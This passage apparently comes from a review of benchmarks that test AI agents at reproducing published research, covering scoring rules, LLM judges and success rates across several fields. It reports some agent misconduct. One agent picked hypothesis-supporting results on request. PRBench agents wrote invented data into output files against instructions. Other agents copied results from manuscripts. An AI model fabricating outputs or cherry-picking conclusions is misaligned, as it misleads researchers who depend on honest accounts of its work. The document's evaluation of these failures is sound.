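Kohler and colleagues exclude coefficients that a system left blank from their main results. Their systems filled in between 67% and 88% of the coefficients. When they count the blanks as F, grades fall and a different system ranks first at the level of whole papers. Excluding missing results made less difference for Holtdirk and colleagues, whose main model produced no usable effect size for 11 of 180 studies. Its recovery rate under the strict rule is 24% without those studies and 22% with them.

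Leaving blanks out of the score rewards an agent for skipping hard cells, but counting every blank as an F penalises it when the original authors never deposited the data. Kohler and colleagues also report a compromise in which a blank counts as an F only if at least one other agent filled in that cell. This seems the fairest of the three, although an agent that makes up a number could turn the other agents' blanks into Fs.

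Kohler and colleagues next average the cell grades within each table and then the table grades within each paper, so every table in a paper has equal weight. Otherwise the largest paper, with 1,433 filled cells, would account for a tenth of the total. Averaging by table first can change a paper's grade. For example, a paper might have one table of 100 descriptive statistics, all graded A, and one regression table of ten cells, all graded D. Averaging over the cells gives 4.7 points, an A, while averaging over the tables gives 3.5, a B.

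Rounding can also raise a grade, because the team converts each table's average to a letter before averaging across tables. If two tables average 4.5 and 3.5 points, they get an A (5 points) and a B (4 points). Those letters average 4.5 points, so the paper gets an A, although the unrounded average of 4.0 would be a B.

Averaging also obscures how the errors are distributed. A table gets a C if every number is 30% off, or if half are perfect and half have the wrong sign. The grade gives no extra weight to the paper's main coefficient, so correct sample sizes can partly offset an error in it.

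Holtdirk and colleagues average the results of repeated runs. If the original effect size is 0.20 and five runs give 0.00, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the mean matches the original exactly, but only one run does.

Agents can score much higher with partial credit than under an all-or-nothing rule. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 93 reproduction tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks.

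### Scoring the conclusion

Many readers care more about a paper's conclusion than its exact estimates. A fixed rule can use the numbers to score whether a reproduction supports the same conclusion, for example by requiring the same sign and significance stars, as in the test with 72 immigration coefficients. Such a rule can penalize a small difference more than a large one. A drop in the t-statistic from 2.00 to 1.93 loses a star and fails, while a drop from 8.0 to 4.0 usually passes, even if the coefficient has halved.

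Holtdirk and colleagues have the agent choose one of three verdicts after its analysis: the same conclusion as the original study, no effect or an inconclusive result, or the opposite effect. The majority of five runs determines the verdict on the study, and a tie counts as inconclusive. The instructions contain no significance threshold, so an agent that gets an estimate of 0.15 with a p-value of 0.13 has to judge whether the claim holds up.

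Instructions can greatly sway this judgement, as Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, another version of the immigration study. They examined the conclusions that Claude Code and Codex wrote after designing and running their own tests of the immigration hypothesis. These tests are robustness reanalysis, but they show how the final step from estimates to a verdict can go wrong. Each agent did the task 20 times with neutral instructions and another 20 times with instructions to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

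| Agent | Instructions | Estimates that were negative and significant | Runs concluding that the hypothesis was supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Seek support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Seek support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates changed little and the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlapped. A score based only on the estimates would have missed almost all of this change. Even with neutral instructions, Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, and a typical run contained around ten estimates that favoured the hypothesis, so it already had plenty to select from.

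Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift to missing decision rules. With neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. Eight did when it was instructed to seek support.

That drop is too small to explain 16 extra verdicts of support. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule had found support, but at least six of the eight later runs with a rule did. The fall in the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan, from ten to two, is more informative. Claude Code often still wrote a rule but apparently no longer relied on it when drawing its conclusion.

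Telling the agents what to believe had much less effect. When the instructions described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, Claude Code found support for that hypothesis in five runs and Codex in four. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Holtdirk and colleagues' supportive and sceptical instructions were closer to this milder version, and they also had little effect. The agent's conclusions matched the original in 80% of studies with neutral instructions, and the rates with the other two versions were within three percentage points of that. The share of effect sizes within 0.05 of the original was 24% with neutral or supportive instructions and 28% with sceptical ones.

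Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.7, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain the contrast. The instructions explain it better. Holtdirk and colleagues' supportive instructions allowed the agent to favour the claim only where a necessary choice was ambiguous, and only with a test that was still fair. They ended, "Commit to this one analysis and report what it shows." An agent that runs one analysis has no other results to choose from, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues' agents ran many analyses and were told to choose among them.

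The starting points also differed. Holtdirk and colleagues' agent already agreed with four-fifths of the claims, so a supportive prompt had limited room to raise the figure. Alizadeh and colleagues began with a published null result and 10% support.

The safest approach is to set the rule for drawing a conclusion before the agent runs and have a program apply it to the estimates. People's conclusions can also differ from what their estimates suggest. Among 73 teams that tested the same immigration hypothesis, the share of a team's results that supported it explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

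### Language models as judges

A formula can be used to compare two numbers, but not to check whether two charts show the same pattern or whether the code follows the paper's method. Many benchmarks leave those checks to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, usually with a rubric that lists criteria and points. In the first example, a rubric might give most of the credit to an agent that chose the right data and model but left out one control, and little credit to an agent that copied the correct 0.30.

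*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) uses a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to grade reproductions of 100 machine-learning papers. It scores each attempt from 0 to 10 with a rubric that the team fixed in advance, and a score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. The judge treats the agent's final report as unverified claims, traces each number to the run that produced it, and can recompute results from saved files. Ordinary code then applies penalties, such as setting the score to zero if the judge flags a number as copied from the paper.

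Three people also graded the attempts, one person per attempt, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that the humans also passed with the share of the humans' passes that the judge also passed. If both shares were 0.82, the humans would have rejected about 13 of the 73 attempts that the judge passed, and the judge would have rejected about 13 that the humans passed. These errors would cancel out, so the overall success rate would still be right.

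An F1 score doesn't show whether false accepts or false rejects are more common. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting the two separately, measured against trusted labels. For a journal screening papers, a false accept would hide a problem, and a false reject would lead an editor to investigate one that doesn't exist.

An LLM judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge attempts to recreate figures from papers, using a separate rubric for each figure. They compared rankings of the attempts with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.66 between two rankings by the judge, 0.30 between two human experts, and only 0.19 between the judge and the humans. Ignoring ties, the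 judge and a human put about 60% of pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. The team had deliberately chosen figures on which this judge disagreed with a simpler one, so agreement may be better on ordinary cases.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer rubrics made LLM judges agree more with each other, but not more with people. A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people a study uses for comparison. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries with those of two human panels. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 for crowdworkers.

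Changing the judging model can change the result even more. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI-written research papers in which the share judged comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on the judge.

Kohler and colleagues avoid LLM judges for their main scores because they consider such judges ambiguous, opaque and poorly validated. They also leave figures out of their quantitative results because grading them would require a model that can compare images. They still use a language model to copy the published tables into the answer key, but checking a copied number against the page is easier than verifying a judge's score of 6 out of 10.

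## Success rates in economics, political science and psychology

Kohler and colleagues ran seven combinations of model and scaffold on their sample of 48 papers in economics and political science. The agents could not see the published results. The team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as GLM-5, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold did best, with the correct sign on 91% of the coefficients it produced and over 80% of them within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values. The same model had the lowest rate of correct signs, 75%, in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Every combination of model and scaffold placed more than half of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors. The strongest systems exactly matched, after rounding, more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors they produced.

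All of these rates leave out the cells an agent left blank. The systems differed a good deal in how much of each table they filled in:

| Scaffold and model | Papers with a usable result | All cells filled | Coefficients filled | Standard errors filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 81% | 77% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 96% | 85% | 84% | 80% |
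| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 79% | 57% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5 | 96% | 77% | 84% | 64% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 96% | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 92% | 66% | 67% | 55% |

Agents rarely failed completely on a paper, but they often left gaps in the tables. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode filled in 86% of the coefficients and got the sign right for 91% of those, or about 78% of all the coefficients it was supposed to produce. By the same calculation, at least 69% were both present and within 1.96 standard errors. These lower figures better show how much of a published table an agent can rebuild.

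The grades for whole papers are less impressive than the rates for single coefficients. The best system on this measure got most of the coefficients' signs right but averaged an A or B on only about 63% of papers. No system averaged an A on more than about a fifth. For single tables, the highest shares were about 60% with an A or B and a quarter with an A.

Agents did better on tables of descriptive statistics, such as the average number of absences in the breakfast study, than on tables of results. This makes sense because an average requires only the right sample and variable, whereas a regression also requires the right controls and estimator. The descriptive tables don't seem to inflate the success rates for coefficients, since excluding them gave similar rates and a similar ranking of the systems.

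Among the other tables, agents did about equally well on main results, tests of mechanisms and robustness checks. This may be because the description they received had a separate specification for each regression. Papers usually describe their main results in the most detail, which might otherwise have made those easier to reproduce.

### The same model in different scaffolds

GPT-5.4 ran in three scaffolds, ranking first in one and near the bottom in another. It filled in only 57% of the standard errors in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 80% in Codex and 84% in OpenCode.

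However, OpenCode was not better for every model. GLM-5 filled in 84% of the coefficients in mini-SWE-agent but only 67% in OpenCode. Performance seems to depend on how well a particular model and scaffold work together.

GPT-5.4 in OpenCode had the best result and was also the most expensive. It took longer per run than the other systems and used many more tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and that companies charge for. It also made more than twice as many tool calls as the others, many of them to read files or run code. The cost comparison excludes the two Codex systems because the team ran them through a subscription that reported no cost per run.

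Kohler and colleagues describe the gains in performance as a function of effort, but their regression gives only modest support for this. Among runs on the same paper, those that produced twice as many tokens scored 0.17 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. The difference fell to 0.10 points (p = 0.099) after the team adjusted for which system produced each run.

If that figure held at any scale, raising a paper's grade by one full step would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many tokens. The true benefit of extra effort could be larger, because an agent that gets stuck may write a lot and still do badly. Measuring that benefit would require an experiment that gave the same agent different token budgets.

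### Testing one claim per paper

Holtdirk and colleagues covered more papers but gave the agent a much smaller task for each one. Their 180 studies come from the SCORE programme and include 84 that human analysts had reanalysed for Multi100. The articles appeared between 2009 and 2018, mainly in psychology, economics and political science. For each study, trained social scientists wrote the focal claim in plain language, without the statistical details.

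The agent had the full paper and the data, and did one analysis in each of five runs per study. Each run ended after 100 messages or $5 in model fees. That capped fees at $25 per study, a small budget for a task that can take a human analyst days.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies with a usable effect size | 169 | 174 | 170 |
| Effect within 0.05 of the original d | 24% | 34% | 31% |
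| Effect within 0.20 of the original d | 50% | 58% | 55% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 80% | 81% | 83% |

Opus 4.7, the main model in the study, had the lowest success rate in every row, but the models tended to succeed on the same studies. For 85% of studies, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 either both got the effect within 0.05 or both failed to. Given their success rates, this would happen for about 58% of studies if their successes were unrelated. Something about the studies, such as the data, the claim or the conversion to Cohen's d, apparently mattered more than the choice of model.

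The 24% also combines results from two different tasks. For some studies, the original data were unavailable, so the team gave the agent data from a later replication. An agent that follows the paper perfectly can still get a different effect from new participants, so a mismatch need not mean that the agent made an error or that the methods section was inadequate. Recovery rates were higher with the original data.

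The size of the difference can be estimated from a subset of 82 studies, most with original data. Opus 4.7 came within 0.05 for 40% of these, or about 33 studies. It did so for about 41 of all 169 studies, so it succeeded on only about eight of the other 87, or 9%. A similar calculation for conclusions gives 95% in the subset and about 66% elsewhere.

The type of data probably doesn't explain all of this gap. The 82 studies are from Multi100, which had already dropped any paper that failed a reproduction attempt, so they were probably easier to reproduce. Still, 40% is a better estimate than 24% of how often the agent could recover an effect when given the paper and the original data. The same model would score higher on a smaller sample made up mostly of studies like these, so percentages from different versions of this sample are comparable only if the mix of data is similar.

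### The comparison with human reanalysts

For the 82 studies, Holtdirk and colleagues compared Opus 4.7 with the people who had analysed the same claims for Multi100:

| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

The human rate for conclusions is higher than the 74% that Multi100 reported, probably because the 83% counts studies rather than individual reanalyses.

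The human analysts were free to choose their own methods, while the agent was told to let the paper's methods section guide its choice of sample, outcome and statistical model. This result therefore does not show that the agent is better than the human analysts.

The correlations fit this explanation. The agent's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the average estimates from independent human analysts who used the same data. A reproduction should be closer to the published results, but this closeness isn't a sign of better statistical judgement.

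The gap between 40% and 28% is also fairly small, at about ten studies, and it disappears at the wider tolerance. Holtdirk and colleagues say the comparison doesn't show that either side is generally superior. A fairer human benchmark for re-implementation would be the SCORE analysts who tried to reproduce published results from the data without the code. They reproduced 43% of papers precisely and 73% at least approximately, but they worked on different papers and were judged by a different standard.

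### Why removing the methods section made so little difference

The most surprising result in the study concerns the text itself. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test with less and less of the paper:

| What the agent could read | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 24% | 50% |
| Paper without its methods section | 24% | 52% |
| Title and abstract only | 22% | 46% |

There are several ways to explain these figures. One is that a methods section adds almost nothing, in which case there would be little point in testing whether an agent can follow one.

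One possible explanation is that agents can infer the specification from the rest of the paper. The team removed methods sections and methods appendices by hand, but kept the introduction, the results and any table that the results section discussed. In the breakfast study, the results table alone shows that the regression controlled for income, age and sex and that the sample had 1,874 pupils. An agent with that table is missing very little of the specification. This could easily explain the middle row, but not the last one, where the agent had no tables.

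With only an abstract, the agent had to work out an analysis from the claim and the data. This may not be very hard for many studies. If an experiment's data file has one column for the treatment and one for the outcome, most analysts would run much the same test. The agent would need the methods section much more for a study that combined several surveys or built its sample in stages. Holtdirk and colleagues favour a similar explanation, suggesting that once the model has found a plausible match between the claim and the data, further detail has little influence on what it does.

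If they are right, the result may reflect how the agent works more than how informative the text is. Even in the 82-study subset, with the full paper available, the agent missed 60% of the effects at the stricter tolerance. The methods sections may not have contained enough detail, or the agent may have settled on an obvious analysis and made too little use of them. The agents recorded the outcome, sample, model and controls they used in each run. Comparing these records with the papers would show whether the methods section brought the analysis closer to the original even when the score stayed the same.

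Scoring by Cohen's d could also hide a real benefit, because an analysis with the wrong controls can pass if the sample is large, and a correct one can fail if it reports different degrees of freedom. Both errors make good and mediocre specifications look more alike.

Replication data reduce the overall difference further. If half of the studies had new data and the methods text couldn't help with those, a benefit of ten percentage points in the other half would average out to only five points across all studies.

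The sample may be too small to detect a difference of five points. The gap between 24% and 22% is about three studies. If switching from the full paper to the abstract changed the result for about 25 studies, as switching from Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5 did, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points either way. The team's statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between the conditions, but they do not rule one out.

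The abstract-only result is therefore most likely due to both easy analyses and coarse scoring. It suggests that an agent can often get a roughly similar effect size without reading the original methods, but it doesn't show that an agent could rebuild the original analysis from the abstract alone.

For the immigration study by Brady and Finnigan, by contrast, a description of the model probably made a large difference. Alizadeh and colleagues found that both agents got the direction and significance stars right for over 91% of coefficients whenever they had that description. The lower rates of 68.6% for Claude Code and 77.8% for Codex, which the study labels "methods alone", probably come from the condition without it.

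The agents' different targets help reconcile the two findings. Alizadeh and colleagues required 72 specific coefficients, each from a specific model, and an agent can't tell from a research question which models those are. In Holtdirk and colleagues' test, any reasonable analysis could succeed if it gave a similar effect size.

The scoring makes the contrast sharper. One of the 72 coefficients has a z-score of 2.458. In a survey of, say, 20,000 people, that is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.035 (2 × 2.458 / √20,000). An agent that found no effect would be within 0.05 of the published result, so it would pass with or without the methods text, but it would fail the test for direction and stars.

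Brady and Finnigan's article is the better test of what a methods description contributes, because the agents had to recover the original analysis rather than find any analysis that gave a similar answer. However, it is only one paper, and the agents also had a detailed guide to the data.

### What changes when the agent has the code

Agents do much better when they can run the original code, although results vary by system. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every answer right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%.

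The rates for whole papers are lower mainly because an agent has to answer every question about a paper correctly. The benchmark has about four questions per paper, and an agent with a 93.4% chance of answering each one correctly would get all four right about 76% of the time.

Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, typically because an R package was missing or the script used a file path that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed such problems every time. When Codex did answer, it was right only 75.5% of the time.

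These rates measure whether an agent can get working code to run again on another machine. They don't reflect broken packages, because apart from the ten questions with missing data, the team included only results that had come out the same in three manual runs. Agents have improved quickly at this task. On the older CORE-Bench, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level in 2024, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively saturated it.

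A rough comparison shows how much the code helps. Kohler and colleagues also started from packages that were known to work, and one of their systems was the same Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Without the code, none of their systems earned an A or B on more than about 63% of papers, and a B allows numbers to be off by up to 20%. With the code, Claude Code got every question exactly right for 78% of papers, a higher rate under a stricter standard. The papers and questions differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

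Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, report an even higher success rate on a narrower task. They used a workflow to try to recover up to three coefficients from each of 92 political science studies that used an instrument to estimate a causal effect. The workflow succeeded for 87% of the studies. It recovered every coefficient where the data and code were accessible, and all of the failures came from incomplete replication materials.

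That 100% includes packages that failed at first. A language model finds the files, identifies the regressions and handles errors, while fixed programs do all the calculations. When a package caused a new kind of failure, the researchers reviewed a proposed fix, added it to the system and ran it again. They had also reproduced at least one result from each of 67 of the studies by hand in an earlier project. For the 25 newer studies, they checked that the system's results matched those from the authors' code, but not that the code's results matched the published article. The result shows that people and a model together can make a varied set of packages run, provided that the packages are complete.

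### A test with newer models

The models in these studies were current in the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on 324 finance and accounting papers. Each paper relies on a natural experiment, such as a change in trading rules that affected only some companies.

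The agents tried to reproduce one main estimate from each paper. To pass, an estimate had to have the same sign as the published one and a p-value of at most 0.10, and it had to be within 25% of the published value or differ from it by only a small absolute amount. If the estimate was too far off, another agent checked the data and code for mistakes but wasn't allowed to search for a specification that came closer to the published value.

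The agents reproduced 128 (42%) of the 305 claims that an effect existed in a particular direction. The rate was 39% for papers where they found neither the authors' data nor their code, and 83% (15 of 18 claims) where they found at least one.

The newer models' 39% came from a harder task than the ones above. The agents had the authors' own data for only eight of the 324 papers. For the others, they built the dataset from the 2026 versions of commercial and public databases, often years after the original researchers had used them. The agents reproduced 45% of the claims when every input came from the original sources, compared with 33% when they had to substitute another source for at least one input.

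Most of the failures involved a different sample. The number of observations was more than 1% off in 141 of the 163 failed reproductions where Gao and Xiao could compare it. The agents may have misread the sample rules, the original paper may have left some out, or the database may have changed since publication. It isn't possible to tell which from the count alone.

People have similar trouble with this kind of task. In the SCORE study, analysts who had only the source data reproduced 38% of papers at least approximately. That is close to the finance figure, although SCORE used a stricter tolerance (15%) and covered many fields. Neither figure measures re-implementation from the authors' own dataset, so the finance results don't show whether newer models are better at following a written method.

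The 83% is also hard to interpret because it is based on 18 papers whose authors chose to share materials and may also have described their methods more carefully. In a comparison of papers on the same natural experiment, having the authors' materials still raised the success rate by 46 percentage points, with a standard error of 12.5.

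## Success rates in medicine, physics and machine learning

In the social-science tests, an agent usually starts from a file of survey answers or economic records and fits a standard statistical model. Medical researchers often have to select their patients from a large register first. In physics, the agent may have to simulate the data, and in machine learning it may have to train a model before it has anything to measure. Success rates in medicine, physics and machine learning range from 0% to 100%, partly because both the work and the tests differ.

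### Five Alzheimer's studies

*Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility* (Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early medical test with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers chose five well-cited studies based on patient records that the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center gathers from 35 research centres. As far as they knew, none of the studies had public code.

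The agents were several copies of GPT-4o with different roles, such as planner, engineer and critic. For each study, they received the abstract, the methods section, instructions on date formats and missing values, and descriptions of 15 to 30 columns that a member of the team had chosen as relevant. A separate program ran their code. Of 55 attempts, 26 failed, often because the agents had written the wrong column name, such as AGE instead of NACCAGE, but they corrected the code every time.

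The team extracted 35 findings from the five abstracts. A mean, median or percentage counted as reproduced if it was within 1 of the published value, and a true-or-false statement counted if the agents reached the same answer. The headline result is that the agents reproduced 53.2% of findings per study, but the paper also gives a total of 25 out of 35, or 71.4%. The following counts, worked out from the published results, fit both figures to within rounding:

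| Subject of the study | Findings | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people get low scores on cognitive tests | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Networks of mood symptoms | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Ethnic differences in Lewy body disease | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Racial differences in diagnosing mild impairment | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| A measure of cognitive change over time | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The lower figure averages the five studies' percentages, so each study counts equally. The higher figure counts each finding equally, and 16 of the 25 successes came from the study of Lewy body disease.

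The type of finding mattered even more. By the same count, 22 of the 35 findings were true-or-false statements, such as whether Hispanic patients were more likely than white patients to be single. The agents got all 22 right. They matched only three of the 13 numerical findings, and all three were median ages. In the study of mild impairment, for example, they found that 48.9% of white participants met the criteria, but the paper's figure was 71.6%.

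All 22 statements were true, and the agents had read them in the abstract. An agent that answered "true" each time would have scored 22 out of 35, or 63%, without opening the data. When the agents stopped to ask for approval, the researchers also repeated the abstract's contents to them. The 25 matches are therefore weak evidence that the agents could have found these results on their own.

The score could be too low because the team used a 2023 release of the data, while four of the five papers date from 2020. The coordinating center keeps adding records, so a correct analysis could give slightly different numbers. This might explain why the agents found an average follow-up of 411 days instead of 387. It is less likely to explain the larger gaps, such as 14 clusters of symptoms where the paper reported four.

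Dobbins and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with the papers'. They write that the agents handled 8 of 14 methods justifiably, although their table lists 15 comparisons, 8 of them successful. The agents generally managed common procedures such as chi-square tests and t-tests, but had more trouble with methods specific to the field. Neuropsychologists normally judge a memory score against those of people of similar age, sex and education, but the agents used unadjusted scores. They also left out two steps of the symptom-network analysis, including the one that identifies clusters, yet reported a number of clusters.

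Missing information may explain some of the failures, because two of the papers cited earlier articles for details of their methods, and the agents did not have those articles. One failure is also debatable. In a regression comparing ethnic groups, the agents used Black patients as the reference group, while the authors used white patients. This changes the printed coefficients but not the estimated differences between the groups.

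### An eye-disease analysis and seven meta-analyses

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without giving it the paper or the code. The original study followed 7,802 eyes (described as patients in the abstract) treated for age-related macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The test covered five stages of research: proposing questions, planning the analysis, preparing the data, running the analysis and describing the results.

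The agent always had the dataset and a data dictionary. In nine runs it had nothing else and only proposed research questions. In another nine it received three outcome definitions from the published abstract and wrote its own analysis plan. In the last nine it received a plan that the researchers had drafted from the paper's methods section. These last runs come closest to re-implementation, but the agent did not have to read the paper itself.

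One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The 17 runs that completed an analysis all gave a median of 2.03 or 2.04 years. The harder target was a hazard ratio of 1.434, which means that eyes able to read five more letters at the start reached 70 letters at a rate about 43% higher.

| | Own plan | Plan drafted from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 9 | 9 |
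| Correct number of eyes (5,978) | 2 | 7 |
| Hazard ratio within 1% of the published value | 7 | 4 |
| No usable hazard ratio | 1 | 1 |

Five of the seven successful runs in the first column gave a ratio of 1.075 per letter. This is equivalent to 1.075⁵, or 1.44, per five letters, so only the unit differs.

Runs with the researchers' plan usually selected the right eyes, but only four of nine got the hazard ratio right, compared with seven of nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan. That difference could easily be chance. The researchers' plan left the number of injections out of the model and explained why, but the agent included it in all eight completed runs. Four of those runs gave ratios that were 12% to 15% too low, and the other four were still correct. It is clearer that a run can get the ratio right without matching the sample, because six of the seven successful runs with the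 agent's own plan had lost 184 eyes by using a strict inequality at a boundary.

The agent also reproduced weaknesses of the original analysis. Several variables violated an assumption of the model, and the original code did not account for patients who contributed data from both eyes. Wu, Fu and colleagues criticise the agent for not checking for these problems. This is a concern for new research, but in a reproduction, fixing the problems could have moved the agent's results away from the published ones.

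The other 2026 medical test measured calculation rather than the ability to interpret a methods section. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies, and a multilevel one allows for studies that contribute more than one result. In *Agreement between ChatGPT and human-derived multilevel meta-analyses*, Ramadanov, Jaeger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the data tables from seven meta-analyses of hip conditions and surgery, along with a detailed specification of the statistical model. A statistician on the team worked from the same tables and instructions, and neither GPT-5 nor the statistician saw the published pooled results.

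Ramadanov and colleagues report close agreement, with a median difference of 8.6% for outcomes measured as averages. But accuracy varied sharply between meta-analyses. All 13 of ChatGPT's averages in four of them were within 15% of the statistician's, while all ten in the other three were more than 25% off. ChatGPT gave 6.33 for each of three hip scores that the statistician put at between 79 and 88. It also gave the same value, 10.38, for pelvic tilt before surgery, pelvic tilt after surgery, and the change between the two.

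The team attributes the large errors to problems in the input tables, such as mixed scales. That fits the clustering of these errors in three meta-analyses, but the confidence intervals cast doubt on some of the close matches too. For traction time during surgery, the statistician got an average of 55.9 (interval 39.0 to 72.8), and ChatGPT got 53.3 (interval 52.2 to 54.4). ChatGPT estimated the standard deviation between studies at 11. With k independent estimates, that spread alone gives a margin of error of about 1.96 × 11/√k, so a margin of 1.1 would require around 400 estimates. ChatGPT therefore probably did not apply the model it was instructed to use, even though its average was close.

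### Physics and astronomy

In much of physics, the researcher starts with equations rather than data someone else has recorded, and may have to derive a formula before writing a program to compute it. A wrong sign or a missing factor can change every result.

A simple example is a substance that decays at a rate equal to the amount left, so dN/dt = −N. If N starts at 1, the exact amount after one unit of time is 0.368. A basic simulation divides the time into steps and at each step subtracts the step length times N from N. Ten steps give 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, and 100 steps give 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. A paper that omits the step size is underspecified, but this gap is easier to handle than a missing rule for incomes because smaller steps bring every analyst closer to the same answer. An agent can keep shortening the steps until the result stops changing. Harder equations may have several solutions,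 though, and a program can return the wrong one.

Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, built 30 tasks of this kind from published papers in 11 areas of physics. Each agent received the text of the full paper and instructions listing the required outputs, and had to write the program from scratch. The researchers chose papers that described their methods in enough detail to stand alone, and physicists at Peking University had reproduced each one first. The best agent was GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold:

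| Part of the score | Weight | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 5% | 78% |
| Correct code | 30% | 43% |
| Accurate data | 60% | 21% |
| Producing all the required files | 5% | 92% |
| Overall | 100% | 34% |

A task counted as complete only if an agent scored above 90% on all four parts. No agent completed any task. The 34% score slightly overstates how well the agents reproduced the results, because a quarter of those points came from understanding the method and producing the right files.

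The gap between 78% and 21% shows that a correct description of a method does little to guarantee a correct result. In a nuclear physics task, the paper used equations in which the particles and the forces on them determine each other, but the agent solved a simpler equation with a fixed force field. It got the overall binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei about right, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, while the task allowed an error of only 0.5 million.

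The agent also misread notation. An older paper used k for the string tension, a measure of the force between quarks, but the agent read it as κ, a different quantity that modern programs use, and combined incompatible formulas. In several tasks, an agent whose simulation failed wrote invented data into the output files, although the instructions prohibited it.

Astronomy has more in common with the social sciences, because researchers often work from public archives. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divided 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most written by one of the paper's own authors. The agents received the data and a copy of the manuscript without its figures and relevant results. An easy task was to count the stars in a catalogue that met four conditions. One of the hardest was to build the part of a cosmological simulation that computes gravity. An answer counted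 as correct if every number fell within a tolerance set by the authors.

The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%, although the paper's abstract still says the top models scored under 20%. Counting only each model's best attempt at a paper raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to 39%, so it succeeded at many tasks only some of the time. Some agents gave up early. The median run lasted 40 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two minutes for OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the lowest score, 14%.

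Ye and colleagues measured leakage by making the agents guess the answers without running code. The models guessed up to 8% of the answers correctly. They conclude that leakage is not a concern, but that depends on the model. OpenAI's o3 scored about 8% by guessing and only 16% when it could run code, so up to half of its score could have come from memory or lucky guesses. When the researchers left the results in the manuscripts, some agents copied them and scored 15 to 20 percentage points higher, or more.

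These models are now more than a year old. The most recent evidence on simulation comes from PaperBenchX, a benchmark by Wu, Tu and colleagues that covers optics, antennas, chemistry, materials, biology and robotics. Agents must use each field's specialised research software. The evaluators then delete everything the agent produced except its submitted program, rerun that program from the start, and score only the new output. An invented data file would therefore receive no credit unless the program could regenerate it. The evaluators also require evidence of how each result was computed.

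On PaperBenchX, the best agent, GPT-6-Astra in Codex, scored 59%, mostly from partial credit, and fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks. For 71 tasks, none of the ten agents achieved a full reproduction. The 13 successes may show progress since PRBench, where no agent fully reproduced a task, but PaperBenchX also has an easier passing standard. It requires a score above 90% overall, so an agent can make up for a weak part with a strong one.

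### Machine learning

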